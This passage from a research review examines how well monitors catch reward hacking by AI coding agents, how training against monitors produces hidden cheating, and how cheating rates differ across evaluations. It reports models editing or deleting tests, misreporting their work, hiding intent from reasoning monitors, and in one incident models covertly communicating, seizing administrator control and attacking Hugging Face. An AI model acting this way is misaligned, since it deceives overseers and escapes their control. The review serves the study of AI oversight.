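- *More reasoning.* Giving the judge a larger budget for reasoning usually raised recall, but Opus 4.6 didn't use the extra allowance, and GPT-5.4 gained nothing from it in one of the tests.
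- *Fine-tuning.* Training GPT-4.1 on transcripts with planted violations helped a lot on a very similar test but made no clear difference on a subtler one. Training it to find breaches of policy in artificial business logs helped slightly on the first test and made the second worse.

Frequent checks appear to be the most dependable of these, but the judge has to read much more text if it starts from the beginning each time. Checking an 800,000-token transcript this way at ten evenly spaced points requires reading 4.4 million tokens. Frequent checks also give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm, so an evaluator would have to measure the false positive rate of repeated checks before comparing long runs with short ones.

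Reading in chunks avoids most of the repetition. In the sandbagging experiment, chunking caught about 93% of the withheld solutions and about 45% of the refusals that the whole-transcript judge had missed. It raised no false alarms on the 293 honest transcripts, which is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1%. Chunking also did better on the shorter transcripts, so its advantage did not come only from undoing the effect of length. Taking the highest of several scores makes a flag more likely at any length, and one short stretch of work may also be easier to judge than many at once.

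Chunking also lets monitors judge transcripts that are too long for their context windows. In its side-task tests, METR gave such transcripts a suspicion score of 0. This affected 23% of runs for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but less than 4% for most other monitors. Scoring unread transcripts as 0 makes longer runs look more honest even if the monitor is equally accurate on every transcript it can read.

How much history a judge needs is unclear. In *StepShield*, GPT-4.1 Mini caught 62% of violations when given the five preceding steps, 60% when given all of them, and 58% when given only the current step. Felicia and colleagues conclude that irrelevant early steps dilute the signal, but the two-point difference is small, and their transcripts had at most 20 steps. In a real coding run, leaving out the early history could remove the instruction that makes a later action a violation.

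Splitting a transcript into chunks works poorly when a violation is spread over many steps. Xu cites an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026) in which an agent distributed an attack across several code changes. Monitors were still easy to evade when given more of the raw history. Adding a monitor that tracked links between suspicious changes cut the share of gradual attacks that escaped detection from 93% to 47%.

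Yang and colleagues split the task between two models. The first reads the whole transcript and records the relevant facts in a neutral ledger, and the second judges only the ledger. With this method, Sonnet 4.5's suspicion gap stayed above 1.5 for most types of violation, even beyond 50,000 tokens. The neutral wording also stopped the refusals. Claude Haiku 4.5 had refused to rate at least 80% of the split-payment transcripts at every length, apparently because it misclassified the request as one for help with money laundering. But the ledger was sometimes worded so neutrally that the second model missed the violation.

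The ledger's advantage may come as much from better instructions as from shorter text. The researchers wrote a separate extraction prompt for each of the four types of violation, while the ordinary judge had only a general instruction to look for suspicious behavior. Xu found that such guidance can make a large difference even in a two-line exchange. Judges often approved replies that gave the wrong kind of information, such as a blood type instead of a delivery address. Adding one sentence that asked whether the value was the right kind for the field raised average accuracy across seven models from 59% to 84%.

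For reward hacking, a ledger could list every change to a test, every access to a file that might contain answers, and every rule in the task description. This would probably help detect familiar cheats. But the second model would miss an unfamiliar cheat if the first model didn't record its steps in the ledger.

### From planted violations to reward hacking

None of the experiments that lengthened transcripts tested cheating on a coding task. They used harmful actions by coding agents, unauthorized payments and data leaks. Many of these actions look wrong even without context. A change to a test file, however, could be cheating or something the user asked for, and the judge may need an instruction from hundreds of thousands of tokens earlier to tell which. Length could therefore reduce accuracy more for reward hacking than for the violations tested. Repeating the task description with every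 chunk, as METR's judge does, should reduce this problem, but it won't help if the relevant information came up midway through the run.

The 30-fold increase in miss rate that Martin and Roger found can't occur on ImpossibleBench's repository tasks either. Judges there already missed at least half of the cheating without any added filler, and a miss rate of 50% can at most double. The cases they still catch may also be the most blatant ones, which could be easier to find in a long transcript.

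Unrelated filler is also a poor imitation of a hard task. In a long project, the steps around a cheat usually involve the same code. They may include an innocent-sounding reason for the change or show that the agent had just failed to solve the problem honestly. *ProgramDistill* (2026), a benchmark built from web apps, shows that difficulty for agents doesn't depend only on length. Its deeper tasks require more repairs that depend on one another. Beyond a depth of four, the amount of text per step grew little but scores kept falling, and deeper tasks remained harder even among runs with similar amounts of text. A judge that has to follow the same chain of repairs may face a similar difficulty, which adding harmless text to a transcript doesn't reproduce.

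Padding also keeps the number of violations fixed, whereas an agent on a long task may cheat several times. The padding experiments can show that extra material makes a violation easier to miss, but not whether repeated cheating offsets that effect. Testing this would require short and long runs in which reward hacking has been independently identified, plus honest runs of the same lengths to measure false alarms.

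## What happens when models are trained against a monitor

Developers can also use a monitor during training by lowering the reward for any run it flags. This changes how the model behaves, and therefore how much of its cheating the monitor catches.

Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs, and a monitor with no false alarms detects 50 of them. If a penalty turns those 50 into honest attempts and has no other effect, the true rate of cheating falls from 10% to 5%, which is a real gain, and the detected rate falls from 5% to zero. But the monitor's recall also falls from 50% to zero because it can't detect any of the remaining cheating, so anyone still using it to measure cheating would conclude that there was none.

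Reinforcement learning can make this worse because it reinforces behavior that scores above average. Suppose honest attempts pass the tests 20% of the time and both kinds of cheating always pass. With the penalty, a visible cheat earns 0, an honest attempt earns 0.2 on average, and a hidden cheat earns 1. The average across the 1,000 runs is 0.23, so training strongly reinforces hidden cheating and slightly discourages honest attempts. Hidden cheating could grow from 5% of runs to most of them while the detected rate stays at zero. If honest attempts passed 80% of the time, the average would be 0.77, and hidden cheating would have a much smaller advantage.

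*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of growth in a number game. Qwen3-8B had to combine some integers into an expression with a given value, and return its solution along with the function that tested it. The monitor caught every run in which the model replaced the test with one that always passed, but it caught no other cheats. Before reinforcement learning, the model replaced the test in 2.0% of runs and, in another 1.6%, removed the test's check on how often each integer was used. After training with a penalty for runs the monitor caught, it never replaced the test but removed the check in about 26% of runs. The result was similar for penalties of different sizes. After training without the penalty, the model replaced the test in most runs, so the penalty reduced cheating overall, but the monitor detected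 none of the cheating that remained.

The game comes from *Countdown-Code* (2026), where a penalty for detected cheating worked well. Every cheat required tampering with a file, so a simple file comparison could catch them all, and the model's true success rate kept improving during training. A penalty is much safer when the detector can catch every cheat.

### OpenAI's coding experiments

OpenAI published the best-known experiments on this problem in March 2025. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues first monitored a frontier model from the same family as o1 and o3-mini while it trained. The model had to add features to code repositories so that all the tests passed. It found two cheats that worked in nearly every training environment: exiting before all the tests had run, and raising an error that caused the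 tests to be skipped.

GPT-4o, a less capable model, served as the monitor. One version of the monitor read only the agent's actions and outputs, and the other also read its reasoning.

| Cheat | Recall from actions only | Recall with reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exiting early | 40% | 93% |
| Skipping tests | 80% | 97% |
| Both | 60% | 95% |

These figures cover two widespread cheats that researchers could find with a text search once they knew about them. Recall may be lower for cheats that nobody noticed. The monitor did find some rarer cheats, including one where the agent recovered a reference solution from compiled files left in the environment.

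The researchers then trained a less advanced model on similar tasks. It could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. They counted a run as cheating if the code passed all the tests but failed once they undid the model's changes to the tests. The reward did not include this check, so it remained a fairly reliable measure whatever the model learned. GPT-4o was again the monitor, but this time it read only the reasoning.

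When the reward depended only on passing the tests, the model cheated increasingly during training, but its reasoning showed its intentions so openly that the monitor's recall approached 100%. In another training run, the model had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. It solved more tasks honestly than the first model and cheated less, but it still cheated fairly often, and the monitor's recall fell almost to zero. In a typical case, the reasoning discussed sensible ways to fix the code, but the agent then changed a test so that it would pass. Baker and colleagues call this obfuscated reward hacking, in which the cheating continues but the signs a monitor relies on disappear.

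The effect of the penalty depended on how long training lasted. For a fairer comparison, the researchers also used the monitor as a filter, drawing up to 32 solutions from a model and keeping the first one the monitor accepted. Early in training, the penalized model produced honest solutions more often than the filtered baseline and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, cheating among the penalized model's accepted solutions began to rise quickly, while the baseline's rate stayed low. But midway through training, the baseline often failed to produce any solution the monitor accepted in 32 tries.

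Developers could in principle stop training before the cheating becomes hidden, but to know when to stop, they would need a way to measure cheating that doesn't depend on the monitor. If they had one that worked on every task, they would have less need for the monitor.

The near-total loss of recall is partly due to the experiment's design. An edited test is visible in the agent's actions, so a monitor that also read the actions might have caught many of the cheats. A test audit did catch them. Baker and colleagues add that complex cheats may be harder to hide this way, though less so as models become more capable.

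During the frontier model's training, the team also used the monitor's flags to decide which environment bugs to fix. They note that fixing only those bugs could gradually favor cheats the monitor misses, a milder form of selection, although they had not seen this happen. Benchmark designers who patch only the exploits their detectors find face the same risk.

### Detected rates in the wrong order

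In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) give figures showing how badly this can distort a comparison between models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on short Python problems to pass the visible tests while avoiding a chain-of-thought monitor, and selected a version that often cheated without showing it. They then tried to repair the model without using the monitor, by rewarding reasoning that helped predict its output. One form of the repair also limited how much the output following a given piece of reasoning could change.

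The last column of this table applies the detected-rate formula to their results.

| Model | True rate | Recall | False positive rate | Implied detected rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained against the monitor | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Repaired, with the limit | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 12.8% |
| Repaired, without the limit | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 23.8% |

The detected rates rank the three models in the reverse of their true order. The first model is an extreme case because the researchers chose it for its hidden cheating. Still, a developer comparing two versions of a model could also rank them wrongly if training had made one harder to monitor. A lower detected rate is weak evidence of less cheating unless the developer has measured the monitor's recall separately for each version.

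### Why accurate monitors can fail in training

A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it will work as a penalty. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems. A solution earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, but the model could overwrite the function that ran the tests. The model wrote no chain of thought, so the monitors could use only its answers or internal states. The researchers repeated each training run with ten random seeds.

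The researchers tested two realistic monitors as penalties: a language-model judge (Qwen3 235B) and a probe that read the model's internal states. Most runs still ended in cheating. The researchers then made artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these did as well as or better than realistic monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

Random errors are less harmful than consistent ones because they don't make any way of cheating safer than another, so the model can't learn to exploit them. With a 3-point penalty and a monitor that is right 90% of the time, cheating earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average, while an honest attempt earns about 1.25. But if the monitor consistently misses one kind of cheating, the model can earn the full 3.5 points by cheating only in that way.

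When trained against the probe, the model first settled on cheats that the probe had missed from the start. Once cheating was common, the model's internal states also shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores. During training against the judge, cheating solutions came to have more of the features, in the code and the surrounding text, that were associated with the judge's mistakes.

In three of the runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Replacing the judge after training would therefore not have solved the problem, and agreement between several judges is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems. All the judges were about equally accurate before training, but the more capable ones held up better when used in it. The model trained with GLM 5.1 as its judge solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7%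 for the one trained with Qwen3 235B.

### A penalty that held

Jiang and colleagues had much better results with HackTrace, their detector that reads a coding model's internal states. They trained Qwen3-8B with the reward

reward = R − λψ

where *R* is 1 if the code passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, ψ is the detector's score from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of passing solutions involved cheating. With the penalty's λ set to 2 or 10, only 1% to 5% did, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%. GPT-5.4 judged which solutions were honest, and its labels had also helped train the detector, so both may have missed some of the same cheating. However, the share of attempts that GPT-5.4 judged honest and that also passed hidden tests rose from 3–6% to 16–17%, so the trained model was solving more problems.

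A penalty based on the words in the final files failed to stop the model from cheating. By step 240 of training, its detector's AUROC on the model's passing solutions had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, so it usually rated honest solutions as more suspicious than cheating ones. Cheating was back up to 46% of passing solutions during training. HackTrace, which had not been part of this model's reward, still flagged 96% of those cheats.

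Penalties based on text can work too, not only those based on internal states. Jiang and colleagues also tried a penalty based on features of the code and tests, such as whether the expected outputs appeared in the solution. It still worked after 240 steps, when only 1.2% of passing solutions cheated. A detector is probably harder to fool when it relies on features the cheat needs. Wording can change while a cheat stays the same, but a hardcoded solution has to contain the answers in some form.

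The penalty must also be large enough to deter cheating. When the penalty weight λ is 0.5, a cheating solution that passes the tests still gets a reward of at least 0.5, while an honest failure gets about zero. At that setting, 81% of passing solutions cheated, about the same as with no penalty.

HackTrace probably succeeded where Wong and colleagues' first probe failed largely because of differences in the training data. HackTrace learned from about 133,000 labeled runs by the same model on similar problems, while the other probe learned from different tasks. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on cheating from their own environment, it suppressed cheating too, although the model's internal states still shifted in training runs with new seeds. Developers can collect such examples only for cheats they already know about. Jiang and colleagues told the model that hardcoding the answers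 was acceptable, which made examples easy to collect but probably made the cheating less subtle than in ordinary work.

### When a monitor reads zero

Models with monitor scores close to zero can cheat by very different amounts. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on Python problems with one visible test each. Two of their monitors used a variation on the truncated-reasoning test to measure how early in its reasoning the model settled on its final answer. Zhou and Tao trained three models with each monitor, changing only the random seed.

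All six models ended with a median monitor score of zero. Three cheated in 9%, 13% and 16% of runs, and the other three in 88%, 93% and 94%. In the three that cheated most, signs of the final answer appeared only after the point where the monitor looked for them. Only tests held out from training reliably distinguished the two groups.

A third monitor, a probe, gave scores of almost exactly zero from the first recorded step, while all three models trained with it came to cheat in 95% to 97% of runs. The researchers had validated the probe at the end of the model's code, but during training they read it after an extra question and answer, where its score was always close to zero. The low scores came from this mismatch, not from the models learning to fool the probe, and they could be mistaken for a sign that the monitor had worked.

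Six runs are too few to establish how often each outcome occurs, and Zhou and Tao chose settings in which cheating was likely. Their monitors were fairly weak, with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.78 before training. But one low-cheating run and one high-cheating run with the same score are enough to show that you can't infer the cheating rate from the score.

### Training on outputs can change the reasoning

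Developers can avoid rewarding or penalizing the chain of thought directly, but training on outputs can still change it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes two ways this can happen, which Marks and colleagues call feedback spillover:

- *Conditional spillover.* Reasoning and output are correlated, so penalizing some content in the output also makes it rarer in the reasoning.
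- *Parametric spillover.* The same model weights produce both, so what the model learns about writing outputs carries over to its reasoning.

If training penalizes a model for mentioning cheating in its final answer, the model may stop mentioning cheating in its reasoning but continue to cheat.

Some experiments support such effects. Zhou and Tao cite work by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) in which training on outputs alone led to obfuscated reasoning that carried over to new tasks. Wong and colleagues cite a related finding by Drori and colleagues (2026). In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), rewarding task success alone sharply reduced monitor accuracy in two of three environments. Adding a reward for avoiding the monitor lowered accuracy in all three.

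Training can also put indirect pressure on a model's reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that when people see a model's reasoning while rating its answers, a reward model trained on those ratings can pass on their preferences about the reasoning, even if the reward model never reads it. Rewarding brevity can also remove information. When Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, a judge's rating of how complete and readable its reasoning was on a set of science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The drop is modest, and the rating doesn't measure how often a monitor catches cheating.

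Training on the reasoning itself isn't always harmful. Zhou and Tao report that Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish cases where the reward for reasoning is aligned with the reward for outcomes, independent of it, or in conflict with it. The two conflict when the tests reward cheating but the monitor penalizes writing about it, because a model can get both rewards by cheating without saying so. The two repairs that Anwar and colleagues tried also trained on reasoning, but they rewarded it for being informative rather than for looking innocent, and both made the remaining cheating easier to detect.

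Developers have also trained on reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. After investigating a similar accident of its own, OpenAI concluded that its models were unlikely to have become substantially harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes OpenAI's evidence as mostly reassuring and as removing 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Such exposure makes reasoning a less certain source of evidence, though it doesn't necessarily lead to the near-total loss of recall that Baker and colleagues saw.

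### How to use a monitor more safely

One promising approach keeps the monitor out of the reward. Ward and colleagues add two sets of new neurons to a model before training. Both sets learn from unflagged runs, but only one learns from runs the monitor flags, and the researchers delete that set after training. The model has no incentive to switch to hidden cheating during training, because visible cheating still earns the full reward.

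In the number game, the model swapped the test in up to 38% of runs before the deletion and hardly cheated afterward. In a version of the game where cheating was impossible, it also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than it had before training. The cheats that the monitor couldn't see never became more common. Training both sets of neurons on every run and then deleting one still left the model cheating about 22% of the time, so directing the flagged runs to one set was essential.

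They also applied a version of the method to Qwen3-32B, training it to imitate recorded multi-step coding runs, some of which contained cheating. The model never cheated, even when prompted to, and solved as many tasks as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. This result is more relevant to coding agents, although imitation gives a model less opportunity to discover new cheats than reinforcement learning does. The method may also work less well if hidden cheating is common from the start, because both sets of neurons learn from every run the monitor misses.

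Discarding flagged runs is easier but less reliable. Wong and colleagues found that it stopped the model's internal states from shifting in ways that lowered the probe's scores. But the model still learned cheats that the probe had missed from the start, and discarding runs did not help when the monitor was a judge.

Problem difficulty also matters, which is consistent with the earlier arithmetic. Without a monitor, all the training runs on the hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of the runs on an easier set. The model could initially solve about 20% of the hard problems and 49% of the easier ones. Training a model on problems it can often solve honestly reduces the incentive to cheat, with or without a monitor.

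Wong and colleagues combined several of these ideas in two other settings. In medical chats, the model earned partial reward for agreeing with patients' wrong guesses. A stronger judge with a lower threshold, along with easier questions, reduced this behavior to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography-writing task, where reward hacking meant inventing facts, a similar approach cut its rate by 86 percentage points, compared with 9 points for a probe. The probe had caught 68% of the cases in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. Recall therefore has to be measured on the model's current behavior as well as on examples collected beforehand.

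Researchers could tell which interventions worked in these studies because they had hidden tests or labels that were not part of the reward. Developers need a similar check to know whether a penalty has worked, but building one for a large software project may be as hard as detecting the cheating.

### What this could mean for long runs

None of these experiments varied the length of the runs, so any claim about how length affects training against a monitor is an inference. Most of the models answered a problem in a single turn, and those in Jiang and colleagues' study had at most three turns of 600 tokens each. Baker and colleagues trained agents on repositories but did not compare long runs with short ones.

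If recall falls with length, a penalty will remove a smaller share of the cheating in long runs. In the earlier worked example, the true rates at 1, 4 and 16 hours were 5%, 10% and 20%, and recall was 90%, 70% and 40%. If training removed only the detected cheating, the true rates would fall to 0.5%, 3% and 12%. The 16-hour tasks would then have 24 times the cheating rate of the one-hour tasks, up from four times, but the detected rate would be zero at every length, apart from false alarms.

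Reinforcement learning could widen this gap if honest attempts succeed less often on longer tasks, since hidden cheating would then have a larger advantage. But cheating on longer tasks may be harder to hide if it is more elaborate. The result also depends on which tasks developers train on. A model penalized mostly in short runs might learn not to cheat at all, or might learn to avoid only the cheats that a monitor can detect in a short transcript.

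## Cheating rates found in evaluations and real use

In ordinary evaluations, nobody knows in advance which runs contain cheating, so a published rate depends on what the agents did and also on who looked, how they searched and what they counted as cheating.

### Attempts in AISI's cyber tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models on cybersecurity tasks. A model has to find a "flag", a secret string hidden in a simulated computer system, usually by exploiting a weakness. The model is expected to hack the system, but only within the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) counts a run as cheating if the model tries a shortcut that the rules forbid or that falls outside the task's scope, even if it fails.

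According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, AISI ran each of five models 475 times. A language model monitor read each run's reasoning and actions, and found attempts to cheat in 14.1% of runs by GPT-5.4, 12.6% by GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% by GPT-5.5, 9.1% by Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% by Claude Mythos Preview. Sampling error on each rate is about 3 percentage points either way, so the difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview is probably real, but neighboring models are too close to rank. Sol's rate doesn't stand out here, although METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

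AISI calls these rates lower bounds. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how often the monitor missed cheating by testing it on examples that people had found by hand. Such tests tend to overstate the share of cheating a monitor catches. AISI also reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and it knows of no successful cheat in them. That is reassuring about blatant cheating, but it doesn't rule out cheats that fooled the reviewers.

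Asking the models about their cheating attempts was not a reliable check, because they did not consistently acknowledge the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. AISI thinks some of the models may have misunderstood the rules. If so, part of the count reflects disagreement about what was in scope, unlike o3's kernel hack in 2025, which o3 itself disavowed.

The models' reasoning was often no more helpful for detecting cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the cheating action in 87% of cases, and that Sol's reasoning showed no sign of anything unauthorized in 40%. Opus 4.7 decides before each action how much to reason, if at all, so the missing reasoning may not be an attempt at concealment. But a monitor that relied on the reasoning would have had little or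 no evidence of cheating in these cases. The percentages cover only the cheating that AISI's monitor caught. If cheating is harder to catch when the reasoning doesn't reveal it, such cases make up a larger share of the total.

Recall may be getting worse with newer models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) concludes from tests of unreleased models that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

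### Severe cases in ordinary coding sessions

Everyday coding work usually has no scorer to cheat. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the research organization Transluce, Zhang (2026) looked for the two nearest equivalents in about 8,600 real sessions. *Overselling* means leading the user to believe that the work is more complete or better tested than it is. *Monitor evasion* means weakening tests, reviews or other oversight without permission. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

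| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The rate for each behavior is about 1.1% across both sets. The study's summary gives a figure of around 2%, which is the rate for SWE-chat alone. The same judge read both sets with the same instructions, so the difference between them probably comes mostly from the users, projects and models. Zhang warns against using these data to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

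A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production. In one session, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a design, but its tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a decision for each one, recorded them as the user's choices, and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. The user then asked where the answers had come from. Other cases were closer to cheating on a benchmark. One agent deleted a failing test it couldn't convert, then told the user that the tests had been converted.

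Claude Opus 5 checked the sessions using detailed written instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed each case flagged as severe, made the best argument that the agent had done nothing wrong, and decided whether to overturn the verdict. This review makes the remaining cases more credible but doesn't recover any that Claude missed. Zhang's team also tried the instructions on 100 random sessions and a small hand-labeled set. At a rate of 2%, 100 random sessions would contain about two severe cases, far too few to estimate recall.

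These rates pool short and long sessions, so they can't show whether severe cases are more common in long ones. A breakdown by session length would also need careful interpretation. Under the instructions printed in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the judge rates an agent at its worst point, and a later correction doesn't cancel a misleading claim. An agent that reports progress fifty times in a session therefore has more chances to get a bad rating than one that reports once, even if each report is equally likely to be misleading.

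### Incidents without a rate

Some of the most serious cases come from investigations of single incidents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR collected incidents from the companies' public documents, from private reports, and from cheating in its own tests. It rated each incident on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much the agent did to avoid detection. It concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to have finished.

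Nobody can calculate a rate from a collection of incidents like this. It also probably underrepresents the most deceptive ones, because an agent that erases the evidence is less likely to be reported. Other incidents may be missing because the companies could redact their private information or quietly leave the exercise. METR did find cheating in a share of the apparently successful runs on its longer tasks, and it reports that share as a minimum.

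According to Rogero, OpenAI's models spent more than two months in 2026 exploiting an internal software management system, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI found out only when the activity crashed the system in early July, so any count of such behavior made in June would have missed it. OpenAI removed the models' access and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate, and soon afterward they attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

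Working out what had happened was difficult even after the attack came to light. METR (2026) had over a thousand extremely long transcripts to examine and handed much of the analysis to what it calls "often-unreliable AI agents". A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the records. A routine monitor would have to find the attack in the same amount of text without already knowing, as these investigators did, that something serious had happened.

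### Three counts on the same benchmark

Cybench is a set of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions, and solutions to many of them are online. Three groups have counted cheating on it, and their results differ by a factor of more than 100.

Hamin and Edelman (2025), of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found successful cheating in 0.3% of the center's logs and called this a lower bound. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), of the security company Dreadnode, report the highest count in *Every Model Cheats*. They also cite an April 2026 review by Stein, Brown and colleagues, whose count falls between the two.

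| | CAISI | Stein and colleagues | Kouremetis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 0.3% | 3.4% | 37.1% |
| Share of | all runs | successful runs | successful runs with no warning against cheating |
| Cases | 4 | 16 of 464 | 78 of 210 |
| What counted | finding the flag or a walkthrough online | finding published solutions or overwriting tests | searching for the challenge's solution, or probing the test system for the flag |

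The third group ran 22 models on 23 of the challenges under three sets of instructions, producing 1,518 new runs. It didn't reread the first two groups' transcripts. The gap between the rates therefore reflects much besides the detector, and it doesn't show that the first two groups missed nearly all the cheating.

Part of the gap with CAISI's figure comes from using different denominators. Without a warning, Kouremetis and colleagues' models made 506 attempts, of which 78 (15.4%) were passes that involved cheating. That is about 50 times CAISI's figure, compared with 124 times when only passes are counted. Stein and colleagues' rate is also a share of successful runs, so the denominator doesn't explain the elevenfold difference between the two studies.

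The definitions of cheating also differ. Stein and colleagues counted runs that used a published solution. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any search for one, identified by the name of the challenge or competition in the query, even if the search found nothing and the model then solved the problem itself. This seems to have happened often, since 21 models passed 205 tasks in total without a warning and 204 with the standard warning, while their passes involving cheating fell from 75 to 30. These totals exclude one model whose run with the warning was invalid. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks without a warning, 11 of them with some cheating, and 20 with the warning, none with cheating.

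Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the warning redirected effort toward honest work. They also conclude that cheating inflated some scores by as much as five times, but this is hard to reconcile with their data. GPT-5.4, the model with the fivefold figure, had two clean passes out of ten without a warning and nine out of eleven with the standard one. If it could solve nine honestly, cheating had probably added little to its score. The broader definition is still reasonable for measuring how often models *try* to cheat.

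The models were also different. In CAISI's older logs, only o3 and GPT-5 succeeded by finding solutions online. Only DeepSeek-R1-0528 appears in both studies, and neither found that it had looked up a solution. That is only weak evidence that the detectors agree, because the model passed just two tasks in the newer study. Cheating rates can differ greatly between models even on the same tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% to 62.8% in a comparison by the company Gray Swan.

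The tools also differed. Kouremetis and colleagues gave their agents commands for searching the web and fetching pages, and 161 of the 167 runs with cheating and no warning involved web searches. The agents that CAISI caught had to reach the internet through command-line and Python tools, so they had more to do before they could cheat.

Instructions don't explain why CAISI's rate was so low, because CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that its prompts had not told models to avoid looking up flags or walkthroughs. Instructions could explain much of the gap between the newer study and Stein and colleagues' review, if the runs in that review came with rules against cheating. In the newer study, the share of passes that involved cheating fell from 37.1% with no warning to 14.7% with a standard warning, and to 5.9% when the prompt listed the forbidden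 actions and threatened automatic failure. With samples of this size, 5.9% is statistically indistinguishable from the review's 3.4%.

If the remaining factor, detection, alone explained the difference between 0.3% and 15.4%, CAISI's process would have caught only about 2% of the cheating. A recall that low seems unlikely because CAISI used several AI reviewers, showed them the intended solutions, and deliberately started with criteria that flagged too much. For Stein and colleagues, the same calculation gives a recall of about 9%. Some judges have done nearly that badly, but a recall of 50% would explain only a twofold difference, and the gap is elevenfold. Better detection probably explains part of each gap, but differences in the models, tools, instructions and definitions probably explain most of it.

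The stronger evidence of undercounting comes from how Kouremetis and colleagues built their detector. They first used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge, then read several hundred runs themselves. The judge did well on short transcripts, but in those with more than 100 messages it missed cheating such as a whole-disk search for files named "flag" around step 200. The average run had about 111 messages, so the problem affected runs of ordinary length. They added a program that searched every transcript for suspicious commands and search terms. The judge reconsidered any run where it and the program disagreed, and people decided the cases that were still unresolved.

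This is a rare observation of a judge missing real, unprompted cheating in longer transcripts, which the padding experiments did not test. But it came from reading runs rather than measuring recall at each length, and the cheating in long runs may have been subtler for other reasons. Like other automatic checks, the added program finds only cheats that someone thought to list, so the judge and the program could still both miss an unfamiliar cheat in a long run.

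None of the three rates includes every kind of attempt. CAISI found that unsuccessful cheating was much more common than successful cheating. Every model in its logs tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, some in most of their attempts, and none succeeded. The categories that Kouremetis and colleagues used don't cover guessing, so guesses aren't counted even in their finding that models tried to cheat in 33.0% of runs without a warning.

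Estimates for other benchmarks differ in similar ways. Kouremetis and colleagues cite an audit that attributed 18–25% of Claude Opus passes on SWE-bench Pro to exploiting the project's Git history, but Cursor's figure of 63% for Opus 4.8 Max covers known fixes retrieved by any route. CAISI's lower bounds range from 0.1% for looking up newer code on SWE-bench Verified to 4.8% for crashing the server on CVE-Bench, a set of tasks about known security flaws. The CVE-Bench figure is high partly because several models found the same loopholes in a few tasks.

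### Whether cheating rises with difficulty or length

If detectors catch a smaller share of cheating as runs get longer, that matters more if cheating also becomes more common. METR's 2025 comparison of HCAST and RE-Bench appears to show cheating rising steeply with task length. Most HCAST tasks are shorter, and o3 cheated 43 times as often on RE-Bench, where its cheating rate was above 30%.

o3 may have cheated on RE-Bench because it could see the scoring function, rather than because the runs were long. METR thinks seeing the function may also have given o3 the idea of cheating. The cheating was concentrated in three families of tasks, and on one task o3 eventually cheated in every run. If length were the main cause, similarly long tasks would be unlikely to differ so much. In one of these tasks, METR asked o3 to use only the methods the designer intended. It still planned to cheat in 19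 of 20 attempts, compared with 16 of 20 without the request.

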